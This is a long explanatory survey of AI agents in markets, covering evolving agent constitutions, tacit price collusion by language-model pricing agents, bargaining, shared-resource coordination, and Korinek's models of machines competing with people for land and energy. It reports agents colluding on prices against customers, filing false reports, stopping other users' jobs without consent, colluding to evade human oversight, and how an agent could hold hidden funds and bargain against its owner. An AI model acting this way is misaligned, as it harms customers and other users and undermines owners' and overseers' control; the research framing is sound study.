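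The ranking was the same in ten runs per constitution with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, where people received between 17% and 34% of the beer. In single runs with gpt-5-mini, pragmatic enforcers again did best. But norm enforcers gave people less than ordinary enforcers did under one method of choosing which rule to rewrite.

These runs are a loose test of the theory, because the pragmatic constitution requires agents to return 30% even when their partner does not share, while the pragmatic type in the theorem shares nothing until it has a large majority. Three of the five pragmatic rules also mention returning beer to people, compared with one of the altruist's two, so a random rewrite is less likely to remove every mention of it from the pragmatic constitution. Testing a constitution that repeats the sharing rule three times and puts no limits on trade would show how much of the advantage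 comes from repetition.

### What rewriting does without selection

Some of the decline may be unrelated to competition. The rewriting step picks one of a constitution's ten slots, including any empty ones, so each rule has a 2.5% chance of being replaced in a round. At that rate, only about 8% of sharing rules would last 100 rounds without being replaced, even if every farm won new farms equally often.

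*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* includes a control for this problem. Its agents solved arithmetic problems, and new agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, the decline mentioned earlier, but it rose from 38% to 67% in the control, where the researchers removed agents at random. The rise could have been chance, or rewriting could favour more elaborate instructions, an effect the researchers could not have separated from selection without the control. Chassang reports no comparable runs, but the differences between the four constitutions still suggest that enforcement matters, because all four went through the same rewriting process.

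Chassang regards equal mutation rates in both directions as optimistic, since there are many ways to weaken a rule about people and few ways to rediscover it. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, show that unequal rates change the long-run result even when mutations are rare. With two types, the ratio of the time each holds the population equals the ratio of their takeover probabilities times the ratio of the mutation rates towards them. If farms turned selfish ten times as often as they turned into enforcers, the 0.2% in the ten-farm example would fall to 0.02%. García and Traulsen also re-examined two standard models of cooperation, one based on repeated dealings and the other on punishment, and found less cooperation under plausible unequal rates.

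The same correction would barely affect pragmatic enforcers in the 30-farm example, where their advantage is in the millions. But that calculation holds only if mutations are rare, and the simulation rewrote part of one in four constitutions every round. Rewriting this often can break up a majority of enforcers faster than selection rebuilds it. How often real agents' instructions change between rounds of competition may therefore matter more than which rules they start with.

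### Reading another agent's rules

Agents can refuse selfish partners only if they recognise them. In Chassang's game, each agent sees its partner's constitution before trading. But the two smaller models struggled to interpret these texts and needed summaries. Outside the game, an agent would gain by displaying a generous constitution and ignoring it. Chassang notes that Anthropic publishes a detailed constitution for its Claude models, but outsiders would struggle to check that the text governs every decision, and a full check might expose trade secrets.

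Computer code is harder to fake, because the program that others read is the one that runs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents submit programs that can inspect each other before play. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither side could do better by replacing its own. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses a program that cooperates only if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. The norm enforcer's rule has a similar circularity, which a language model has to resolve by judgement instead of proof.

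Transparency also has a downside for people. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs with partial information about one another and found that more information led to more cooperation. They treat that cooperation as a model of collusion, in which AI agents protect each other from human oversight. Chassang's mechanism has the same weakness because it works for any rule. Agents could instead refuse any partner that shares with people, and they would give up less by following that rule.

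An agent also loses when others mistake it for an exploiter. In Glass's game, being shared with is worth about five times what an agent gives up by sharing, so a misread agent loses far more than it would by sharing with one exploiter. Strategies that shared selectively still did well in that game, but they shared with other agents, who could share in return, whereas the people in Chassang's game have nothing to give back.

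Chassang suggests that agents could instead judge partners by their past choices, and that developers should train them to report misconduct. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested a reporting system in simulated markets for advertising and chatbots and in a shared fishery. A single report was enough to remove an agent. Half of the agents ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code, and in the two markets they filed false reports against competitors. The system removed good agents there nearly as fast as bad ones. The bad agents reported more honestly in the fishery, where overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

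The most reliable alternative in these tests gave each agent a reliability score and penalized each additional false report more heavily. An agent starts at 0.67. If its first false report counts three times as much as an accurate one, and its second counts six times as much, two accurate and two false reports lower its score to 0.29. With equal weights, the score would be 0.57, so the agent could keep mixing honest reports with false ones. This design ranked first or second in 11 of 12 settings, but it relied on another language model to check reports, and a more sophisticated agent might learn to fool that model.

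### Agents that need no partner

Refusing to trade with a selfish agent hurts it only if it needs to trade, so the gains from trade limit how much agents can make one another share. Suppose a selfish farm learns to grow both crops and can make a fraction θ of the usual beer on its own. Among norm enforcers that share a fraction s, it invests θ while each of them invests 1 − s, so it spreads whenever θ is greater than 1 − s. If agents are supposed to give people half of their output, the selfish farm needs to be just over half as productive alone to spread. If they are supposed to give a tenth, it needs to be more than 90% as productive.

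Chassang accepts that the approach fails if production becomes concentrated and integrated. It could still work if a few companies supplied most of the underlying language models, as long as many separate agents used them and depended on one another. However, agents built on the same model might overlook the same kinds of selfish behaviour.

### Rewards from people

People could also reward the farms that share. Suppose they controlled a fraction x of the new farms in Chassang's game and gave them only to those farms. A rare selfish farm would still win 1/(1 − s) times its proportional share of the remaining new farms, but it would fail to spread as long as x was greater than s. To secure half of the beer without help from enforcers, people would need to control more than half of the new farms and correctly identify the selfish ones.

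In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, people control AI systems by choosing which ones to restore after a shared failure. Selection can then favour systems that help people, even though helping slows those systems' growth in normal times. The reward has to go specifically to the systems that helped, because a general improvement in human welfare also benefits systems that contributed nothing. The reward stops working if people judge the systems too inaccurately or if the systems learn to restore themselves.

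People can also become less willing to judge AI systems, because telling helpful ones from selfish ones takes effort and people who make no effort benefit too. In the model, when everyone benefits equally, selection favours people who leave the judging to others. If those who judge get some private benefit, judging can survive, but only when enough people already do it.

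## Pricing and bargaining power in markets run by AI agents

An AI agent can follow its instructions, hide nothing from its principal and still shift surplus from one group of people to another. Surplus is the gap between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. If a buyer would pay up to $60 for a lamp and its owner would accept as little as $40, the surplus is $20, and the price determines how they split it.

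### How prices stay high without an agreement

Sellers collude tacitly when they hold prices above the competitive level without ever agreeing to do so. Many experiments on AI pricing use the same small market. In the version with two firms, each unit costs 1 to make, and out of 100 customers firm 1 sells to

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator accounts for customers who buy from neither firm.

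The competitive price is the one at which neither firm could gain by changing its own price alone. In this market it is 1.47, and each firm earns 22.29 per period. A single owner of both firms would charge 1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. Raising the price from 1.47 to 1.92 costs customers about 39 per period. The firms gain about 23 of that, and the other 16 is lost because some customers stop buying.

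If its rival stays at 1.92, a firm that cuts its price to 1.66 earns about 41 that period, a gain of about 7.5. But if the rival then returns to 1.47 permanently, the firm loses about 11.5 in every later period. Undercutting is then worthwhile only if the firm gives profit in each period less than about 40% of the weight it gives profit in the period before. Two pricing programs that have each learned how the other responds can therefore keep prices high without communicating.

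Economists measure the result by the profit gain,

(π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N),

where π is the average profit per firm, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. It is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion.

### Pricing programs that learn by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to document such strategies clearly in self-taught programs. Each program could choose among 15 prices and stored only the last price of each firm. It kept a table of 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries, each estimating the long-run profit from charging a given price after a given pair of past prices. The program chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. It updated the relevant entry after every period.

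The profit gain settled between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. When one program cut its price, the other retaliated with a temporary price cut, and both then raised their prices again. Collusion weakened with more firms but remained substantial with three or four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because badly trained programs might have failed to find a better price. Calvano and colleagues checked this by making punishment impossible or pointless. Programs without memory earned little more than the competitive profit. When programs gave each period's profits only 35% of the weight of the previous period's, the profit gain fell to 16%, and the coarse grid of prices could account for up to 12 points of that. Hadfield and Koh discuss later work that still traces algorithmic collusion to too little experimentation. Customers pay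 the same whatever the cause, but if too little experimentation is the cause, forcing programs to experiment more would lower prices.

These programs were also slow. With mid-range settings, they took about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half for a shop that changes its price every minute.

### Language models as pricing agents

Language models are already trained, so they don't need that long learning period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 in charge of both firms in the market described above for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not mention collusion, include the demand formula or identify the rival as a computer.

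Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions the researchers tried, with 21 runs each. In one set, they repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and profits came close to monopoly levels. In the other, they told the agent that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69. Telling the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones should make undercutting more attractive, but the average stayed at 1.69.

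Judging by their notes, the agents seemed to be avoiding price wars. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting. Prices rose by 0.039 on average with the first sentence and fell by 0.038 with the second. Both replacements also erased some of the agent's other notes, but that loss can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

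The August 2026 revision of the paper includes a rerun with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Prices averaged 1.79 and profits averaged 27.19, which is a profit gain of 43%. The firms' owners therefore still gained at their customers' expense with the newer model.

When the agents bid in auctions, the seller lost instead. Two GPT-4 bidders each kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value when their instructions stressed the benefit of low bids, compared with 0.6% when the instructions stressed winning.

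### Markets with several companies' models

Competing shops will often use different models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested a four-firm version of the market with the cheapest models from four providers. In this version, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column of the table shows customers' surplus, scaled so that monopoly is 0 and competition is 1.

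| Models setting prices | Average price | Profit gain | Customers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.32 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.94 |

The GPT firms earned less than competitive firms would have, only because their prices often drifted so high that customers left. Customers were worse off than under a monopoly, and no one gained what they lost. A regulator who looked only at profits would mistake the low profits for a sign of fierce competition.

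Using a variety of models doesn't reliably protect customers. They did best with one model of each kind, but two Gemini and two Claude firms reached a profit gain of 92%, the highest of any combination. Lee ran each combination only 20 times with minimal reasoning, and expects the ranking of models to change as providers replace them.

The firm whose agent raised the price rarely gained the most. In the market shared by Gemini and DeepSeek agents, the Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek firms 1.79. That small difference gave the owners of the DeepSeek firms a profit gain of 87%, compared with 59% for the owners of the Gemini firms. The gap persisted because, once prices had settled, Gemini agents responded to a new undercut by lowering their own prices only about a fifth of the time. A law that punished whichever firm led the price increase would often miss the firm that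 gained most.

An agent may collude even if it has said it won't or has been told not to. GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it would not help sellers collude. Lee describes a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written ban on collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Lee also cites a study of real markets, in which Assad and colleagues (2024) found that margins at German petrol stations rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. That software predates pricing by language models, so the finding is weak evidence of how large the models' effect would be.

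### Haggling between stronger and weaker agents

When two people reach a deal over a single item, one person's gain is the other's loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested this with real goods, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. Claude agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants were 69 employees with $100 each to spend, The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports. In two of the four versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the larger Opus 4.5, according to TechWyse's *Anthropic’s Project Deal Ran AI Agents as Buyers and Sellers*.

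VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each gap is more than a tenth of the average deal of about $22. People with the weaker agent lost this money to people with the stronger one and did not clearly notice.

These figures also show how an AI provider could gain from an arms race. Suppose the stronger agent costs $1 more per deal and the two effects add up. If both sides upgrade, the price rises by only $0.23, and the provider collects an extra $2. The buyer and the seller would both prefer to return to the weaker agents, but either one who switched back alone would save $1 and lose more than $2 on the price.

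Other experiments also show that the choice of model matters, but they don't show that the best model always wins. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) simulated purchases and found that larger models obtained bigger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the price reduction varied by up to 14.9% depending on the seller's model. This favours businesses if they can afford better agents than their customers can.

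*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models haggle over a house and varied how much each side needed the deal. One prompt describes a buyer with young children, an impatient wife and no other house to consider. When selling, GPT-4.1-nano, a very small model, often took the whole surplus, while GPT-4o-mini did badly even when it had the advantage.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found nearly the opposite of Project Deal in supply-chain negotiations, where more capable models tended towards balanced splits. When a higher retail price increased the surplus, buyers using GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini took a larger share of it, while the share of buyers using the flagship model stayed fairly stable. A firm that pays for the strongest purchasing agent could thus end up with less than a cheaper agent would have won. The two results need not conflict, because a model's bargaining skill and its tendency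 to press an advantage can vary separately.

People can also choose how stubborn their agents are. Hadfield and Koh point out that a principal often benefits from a negotiator who is less eager to agree, and that software makes such preferences easy to set. Suppose the lamp's owner tells their agent to refuse anything below $52, and the buyer tells theirs to refuse anything above $48. Either instruction would pay off against a flexible opponent, but together they prevent the sale, so neither side gets any of the $20.

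### Agents that shop for people

Consumers could gain a lot from having their own agents. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect AI agents to search, compare and negotiate at very low cost. An agent could also give someone who buys a house once a decade the experience of someone who buys houses constantly.

AI agents can save shoppers money by making price quotes cheaper to get. Suppose sellers' prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200, so that the lowest of n quotes is $100 + $100/(n + 1) on average. If each quote costs $10 of a shopper's time, the shopper does best by getting two, for an expected total of $153 including the search. If an agent can get quotes for 10 cents each, the best number is about 31, for a total of $106. The shopper keeps the $47 difference, which comes partly from saved time and partly from the sellers. Sellers might respond by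 competing harder, which would lower prices further, or they might hide their prices or use their own pricing agents to keep prices high.

The agent also has to know what the shopper wants. Shahidi and colleagues separate two sources of error: people can't fully describe their preferences, and agents misread what people do say. They expect selling a house to be easier to delegate than buying one, since a seller mostly weighs price against speed while a buyer may care about dozens of things. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Liang (2025) in which AI stand-ins search an unlimited pool of other people's stand-ins for a match. When enough characteristics matter, even small errors, which benefit nobody, make the matches so poor that people would do better to meet just two others in person.

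Consumers may be better off when their AI agents make some purchasing mistakes. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Dai and Koh (2024) in which such mistakes lower market prices enough to outweigh the harm from worse purchases. For example, an agent that gives brands less weight than its owner does will sometimes buy the wrong product, but it also makes sellers compete harder on price.

Predictable mistakes are more dangerous than unpredictable ones because others can exploit them. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that Affonso (2026) found that platforms and sellers separately learned complementary ways to exploit shopping agents' biases at consumers' expense, without any agreement between them. If agents tend to pick the first listing, for instance, a platform can charge more for that position and the seller who buys it can raise the price, so the two share the money the shopper loses.

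A shopping agent might also favour offers written by a model like itself. The evidence for this is indirect, because it concerns choosing contacts rather than products. Lee mentions an experiment by Papachristou and Yuan (2025) in which language models that were forming networks preferred links to similar models. If the preference carried over to shopping, sellers would have to use the popular models to reach customers, and the providers of those models could charge for it.

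How buyers, sellers and platforms divide the surplus depends heavily on who supplies the shopping agent. Shahidi and colleagues note that a platform's decision to admit or exclude rival agents will affect this split.

### One agent each or one for everybody

Giving every person a loyal agent can leave the whole group worse off. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied users who shared a limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared a separate agent for each user, able to message the other agents, with a single coordinator that served everyone.

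| Shared resource and measure | Opus 5, separate | Opus 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate | Sonnet 5, one coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: value of finished jobs, relative to the best possible | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software release queue: value of accepted changes, relative to the best possible | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic: urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% | 65% | 74% |

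Most of the shortfall was waste. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. But GPT and Qwen agents also took resources from other users, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually produced more value overall, so part of what one user lost went to others.

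In a fourth task, groups placed a shared food order or booking, and the coordinator honoured one user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did. The separate agents nearly always passed the request on, but the agent placing the order often had not read it yet. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% of reruns without the check. Better instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic team to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The losses therefore seem to come largely from poor procedures, which people can change when they control the system.

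One drawback of a shared agent is that whoever runs it decides whose request comes first. Another is that it helps only people who want to coordinate. If competing shops let one shared agent set their prices, it would charge their customers the monopoly price.

### What it would take for the agent to keep the money

The agents in these experiments kept none of the surplus. If a pricing agent earns its firm an extra $10 a day, the firm's owners receive that money and pay the agent's provider. The provider can charge nearly $10 a day if nobody else sells an equally good agent, but little more than the running cost if many do. Human negotiators can keep part of such gains. Shahidi and colleagues attribute the high fees negotiators earn in adversarial deals to the scarcity of the best negotiators and to strong incentives for effort. A provider can copy an AI agent, so the agent itself isn't scarce,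 although access to it may be.

To keep part of the $10, the agent would need a use for money or computing power other than increasing its principal's profit. It would also need an account that its owner could not empty, either because the agent had a legal right to the money or because the account was hidden. Finally, it would need bargaining power, meaning that it could do worse work unless it got a cut and that its owner could not replace it with a copy that would work without one.

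Agents could gain that bargaining power by colluding. If every available agent held out for the same cut, the owner would gain nothing by switching. The agents in the pricing experiments kept prices high without exchanging messages, which makes such collusion somewhat plausible. But those agents were instructed to make money for their firms, and high prices did that. To hold out against their owners, many agents would have to share a goal that their owners had not given them.

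## Competition for land, energy and computing power

An AI agent whose earnings all go to its owner can still leave other people with less, because it uses electricity and its data centre takes up land. If these are scarce, they go to whoever pays most. Korinek has studied this competition by treating people and machines as two populations that share one economy.

### Two populations in one economy

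*Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018) drops the usual distinction between people who consume and machines that receive investment. Both supply labour and absorb output to maintain themselves. People absorb food and housing, while machines absorb electricity and replacement parts. The number of each rises or falls with the resources it receives. Korinek notes that absorbing resources does not require consciousness. A computer virus already does it without owning anything.

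Each population has a subsistence level, the amount of output per member that it needs to keep up its numbers. For people, Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, offers the rule

next number = current number × (1 + n) × min(1, x/s),

where n is the normal rate of population growth, x is what each person gets and s is subsistence. If n is 1%, the population grows by 1% a period as long as people get at least subsistence, and shrinks by about 9% if they get only 90% of it.

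The economy also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. In Korinek's main example, output is

Y = T^α × (A_h H + A_m M)^(1 − α).

Here T is the fixed factor and α is the share of income it earns. Each of the H people supplies A_h units of labour, and each of the M machines supplies A_m. Adding the two kinds of labour together means that a machine can do any job a person can, only faster or slower. Because T cannot grow, each extra unit of labour adds less output than the one before.

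### The absorption frontier

The absorption frontier is the set of combinations of people and machines that the economy can sustain indefinitely without waste. Suppose T is 100 and α is one half, so that output is 10 times the square root of total labour. Each person supplies 1 unit of labour and needs 1 unit of output. Without machines, the economy supports 100 people, who produce 100 units.

Suppose a machine also supplies 1 unit of labour and needs 1 unit of output. The economy then supports 100 people and machines in any mix, so every machine takes the place of one person. A machine that merely matches a person is a bad deal for people because the land is already crowded. With 100 workers, another unit of labour adds only half a unit of output. A machine has to supply more than 2 units of labour before it adds more than it absorbs. Korinek's general condition is

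(1 − α) × A_m/s_m > A_h/s_h,

where s_m and s_h are the subsistence levels of machines and people.

If a machine supplies 6 units of labour and still needs 1 unit of output, the economy can support more people with machines than without them. The number of people depends on who owns the land. In the table, people and machines each earn what their labour adds to output, and they split the rent in proportion to the land they own.

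| Share of land that people own | People | Machines | Total output | People's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 | 120 | 300 | 60% |
| 80% | 171 | 198 | 369 | 46% |
| 50% | 129 | 331 | 460 | 28% |
| 36% | 100 | 400 | 500 | 20% |
| 10% | 31 | 541 | 573 | 5% |
| 0% | 0 | 600 | 600 | 0% |

When people own all the land, each machine absorbs 1 unit, which is what its labour adds. People get the other 180 units, of which 150 are rent and only 30 are wages. One person's labour adds just a sixth of a unit, far below subsistence. Korinek points out that this outcome could mean either that people own the machines along with everything else or that the machines are "emancipated but broke".

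If machines get a fifth of the land, the number of people falls only from 180 to 171, because the extra machines raise the rent on the land that people keep. There are more people than there were without machines as long as people hold more than 36% of the land. At 36%, the population is the same as it was without machines, but people receive 20% of output instead of 100%.

Machines could come to hold land by starting out with some, by being more productive, or by being more patient than people. If people sold 2% of their remaining land each year, they would have 36% of their original land left after about 50 years. Korinek also lists routes outside the market, including force and the agency rents discussed earlier. A machine that diverts the income from land affects people in much the same way as one that owns it.

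The table counts people living at subsistence, so 180 of them are no richer than 100 were. If the population stayed at 100 and people owned all the land, their income would be highest with 133 machines, at 1.67 units per person instead of 1. This version better fits Korinek's later rule for people, under which extra income makes them richer but not more numerous.

### An economy without people

In the last row of the table, 600 machines produce 600 units of output and use all of it. Korinek rejects as a fallacy the common objection that such an economy would collapse for lack of customers. A firm that makes cooling equipment needs a paying customer, but that customer can be a data centre that spends its income on maintenance.

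The claim is only that such an economy could keep going. It assumes that machines can do every job their own upkeep requires, from mining copper to repairing power lines. If one essential job needed a person, the machines would have to support enough people to do it. The claim also assumes that the machines already control the land, without explaining how people lost it.

In Ely and Szentes's machine-only economy, owning all the electricity does not help people, because the economy makes nothing for them to buy. Korinek's example has a single good that people can eat and machines can use, so people can always buy food with their rent. The table's result that land protects people depends on that assumption.

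If the productivity of machines keeps growing in the long run, Korinek concludes, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People keep everything beyond what the machines need for subsistence, as in the first row of the table.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into what people consume.
- Machines need something that only human labour can help to make.

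The ownership condition seems stricter than necessary, at least in the numerical example. When a machine supplies 6 units of labour and people own a tenth of the land, their share supports only 31 people. If machines become four times as productive and people still own a tenth, rents rise so much that it supports about 117. In the example, people are ruined if they keep losing land. Korinek may well expect them to keep losing it once machines can own property, since a growing population of machines would keep bidding for more.

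The condition about resources is hard to meet because people and machines both need energy for nearly everything, even if data centres in a desert would not compete with farms for soil. Dependence on human labour could protect people for a while, but it also gives whoever controls the machines a strong reason to automate the remaining jobs.

### The Malthusian scenarios

Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would use up any gain in output and keep most people near subsistence. Industrial countries escaped this because their output grew faster than their population. Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz have considered two ways machines could bring the problem back, according to a Darden School of Business article on Korinek's work.

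In one scenario, the richest people buy technology that greatly increases their intelligence, until they are in effect a separate species. They outbid everyone else for scarce resources, and most people's incomes fall below subsistence. The human share of output need not fall, because the people who gain are human. In the other scenario, superintelligent machines separate themselves from humanity and take a growing share of resources for their own use, so the human share falls.

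The early stages of the machine scenario would probably look like ordinary prosperity. Machines would at first compete mainly for things like silicon, which few people want for themselves, and would supply cheap goods in return. Trouble would begin once there were enough machines to raise land and energy prices faster than people's incomes. The population could then shrink even without starvation, because people who can't afford a home with room for children may decide not to have any.

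A simple example shows how human real income can fall while output grows. Suppose the economy has 100 units of energy a year. People have a money income of 50 and spend it all on energy, which stands in for everything they need. Machine owners spend half the value of what their machines produce on energy. The price per unit of energy is total spending on it divided by 100.

| Output per unit of energy used by machines | Machine output | Machine spending on energy | Price of energy | Units that people can buy | Value of 30 units |
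|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 4 | 300 | 150 | 2 | 25 | 60 |
| 8 | 700 | 350 | 4 | 12.5 | 120 |

Machine output rises sevenfold while people's purchases drop from 50 units to 12.5, even though their money income has not changed and nobody has taken anything from them. If people need 20 units to live, they fall below subsistence once the price per unit passes 2.5.

Now suppose that people own 30 of the 100 units and have no other income. They can keep 30 units at any price. At a price of 1 they have less energy than people with an income of 50, but at any price above 1.67 they have more. At a price of 4 they could sell 10 units for 40 and still have enough to live on with the remaining 20. Owning the scarce resource protects them from the price rise that ruins people who depend on wages or a fixed allowance.

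They keep this protection only until they sell the source of the energy. Someone who sells the right to one unit a year for 20, and earns 5% on the money, gets 1 a year. That buys one unit when the price is 1, but only a quarter of a unit when the price is 4. This is one reason why Korinek's policy options include a "human reservation", meaning property rights that people hold under restrictions. Another option is a regular subsistence income, but it would have to follow the price of energy. Buying 20 units would take 20 at the start of the example and 80 at the end.

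In the meantime, energy sellers' revenue rises from 100 to 400. If people own the energy companies, that money still goes to people, but those who own no share of the companies lose out. A government could tax these scarcity rents and redistribute the money, as a later section discusses.

The example also depends on the supply staying at 100. If it grew to 400 while spending rose to the same 400, the price would return to 1 and people could buy 50 units again. Power companies can build more plants, so energy is scarce mostly because new supply takes time. Computing power is similar. Memory chips for AI are in short supply now, but high prices encourage manufacturers to make more. Land is the clearest example of a fixed resource, but machines can move to places where few people want to live.

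### Why comparative advantage is not enough

Economists usually answer the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do by citing comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Rich countries trade with poor ones on this basis, and by the same reasoning people should always have something to offer machines.

Suppose a machine can make 1,000 parts or 100 translations in a day, and a person can make one part or one translation. For each translation, the machine gives up 10 parts and the person gives up only one. The person should therefore translate and the machine should make parts. If the machine's owner trades 8 parts for each translation, the person gets 8 parts a day instead of 1, and the owner saves 2 parts on every translation.

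If a day's food and housing costs 20 parts, however, the person still can't live on the earnings. The highest possible price is 10 parts, because above that the owner would have the machine translate instead. This limit falls as machines improve. If a machine could make 500 translations a day, the owner would give up only 2 parts for each, so the person could earn no more than 2.

In an interview, Pethokoukis's *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI* (2022), Korinek points out that the theory of comparative advantage predicts that both sides can gain from an exchange, but not that the terms will be good enough to make a living from. The gain is measured against what each side would have without trade. A poor country that stopped trading would still have its farmland, but a worker who owns no land may have nothing to fall back on, especially if machines have made land expensive.

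Korinek cites the economist Wassily Leontief, who in 1983 compared the future of human labour to the fate of farm horses after tractors arrived. A horse could still pull a plough, but its work no longer covered the cost of feeding and stabling it. Horses owned no land and could not vote, so the comparison is most relevant to people whose only income is their wages. How far wages would fall depends on which jobs machines can do and how many machines there are, which the next section covers.

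### Electricity use today

Korinek has tried to divide spending between people and machines. In the US accounts for the second quarter of 2018, consumption (which Korinek labels human absorption) was 68% of GDP, investment (machine absorption) was 18%, and government spending (shared absorption) was 17%. These add up to more than 100% because the US imported more than it exported. The 18% is a poor measure of what AI absorbs because it includes houses and office buildings that no AI controls. Korinek also thinks it misses most of the relevant spending, which firms record as running costs.

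Korinek also suggested that the high pay of programmers, the price of land in Silicon Valley, and the growing wealth of technology companies may be signs that a growing share of resources is going to machines. All three are equally consistent with an ordinary investment boom.

Electricity use is a more direct measure of competition for a scarce resource. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, 17% more than the year before. Use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The report projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. In November 2026, the agency's new projection was roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026; Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres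 will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

These amounts are still a small share of world electricity use. The agency expects world consumption to rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. On those figures, data centres' share would rise from 1.7% to about 3%, and they would account for about a tenth of the growth. Many data centres also run services that have little to do with AI.

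AI's energy use has kept growing despite better efficiency. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen by a factor of ten or more each year, but video generation and work by AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Supply is slower to respond. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and the agency expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. Meanwhile, firms that already own turbines, chips or grid connections can earn scarcity rents.

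### What households pay

More demand for electricity can raise or lower its price. Much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so where there is spare capacity, a large new customer can lower the average price by sharing that cost. Prices tend to rise where supply is tight and the utility has to build new plants and lines.

US studies have found modest increases in residential electricity rates so far. EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026) reports on research that used utility data from 2010 to 2024. The effect was 5.6% for customers of investor-owned utilities, and the researchers found no increase at cooperatives. At the July 2026 average price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 2.1% effect would add about $3.80 to a household's monthly bill for 1,000 kilowatt-hours.

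*Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a smaller figure from a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania working paper covering 385 data centres and 42 utilities. Data centres added between 2020 and 2025 raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or $1.70 a month for the same household. That was only about 4% of the total rise in household prices over the period. Industrial customers paid an extra $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about 15% of the total rise in their prices.

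The researchers found a clear price increase only from data centres that rent space to other businesses, not from those that belonged to the largest technology companies. Both studies rely on an estimate of what prices would have been without the data centres, because nobody can observe those prices.

Averages also don't show which households pay the most. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* describes a study in which poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. Some companies have promised to protect households from these costs. Anthropic, for example, says it will cover consumer price increases caused by its data centres, but EconoTimes notes that the companies' announcements don't include before-and-after figures for household bills.

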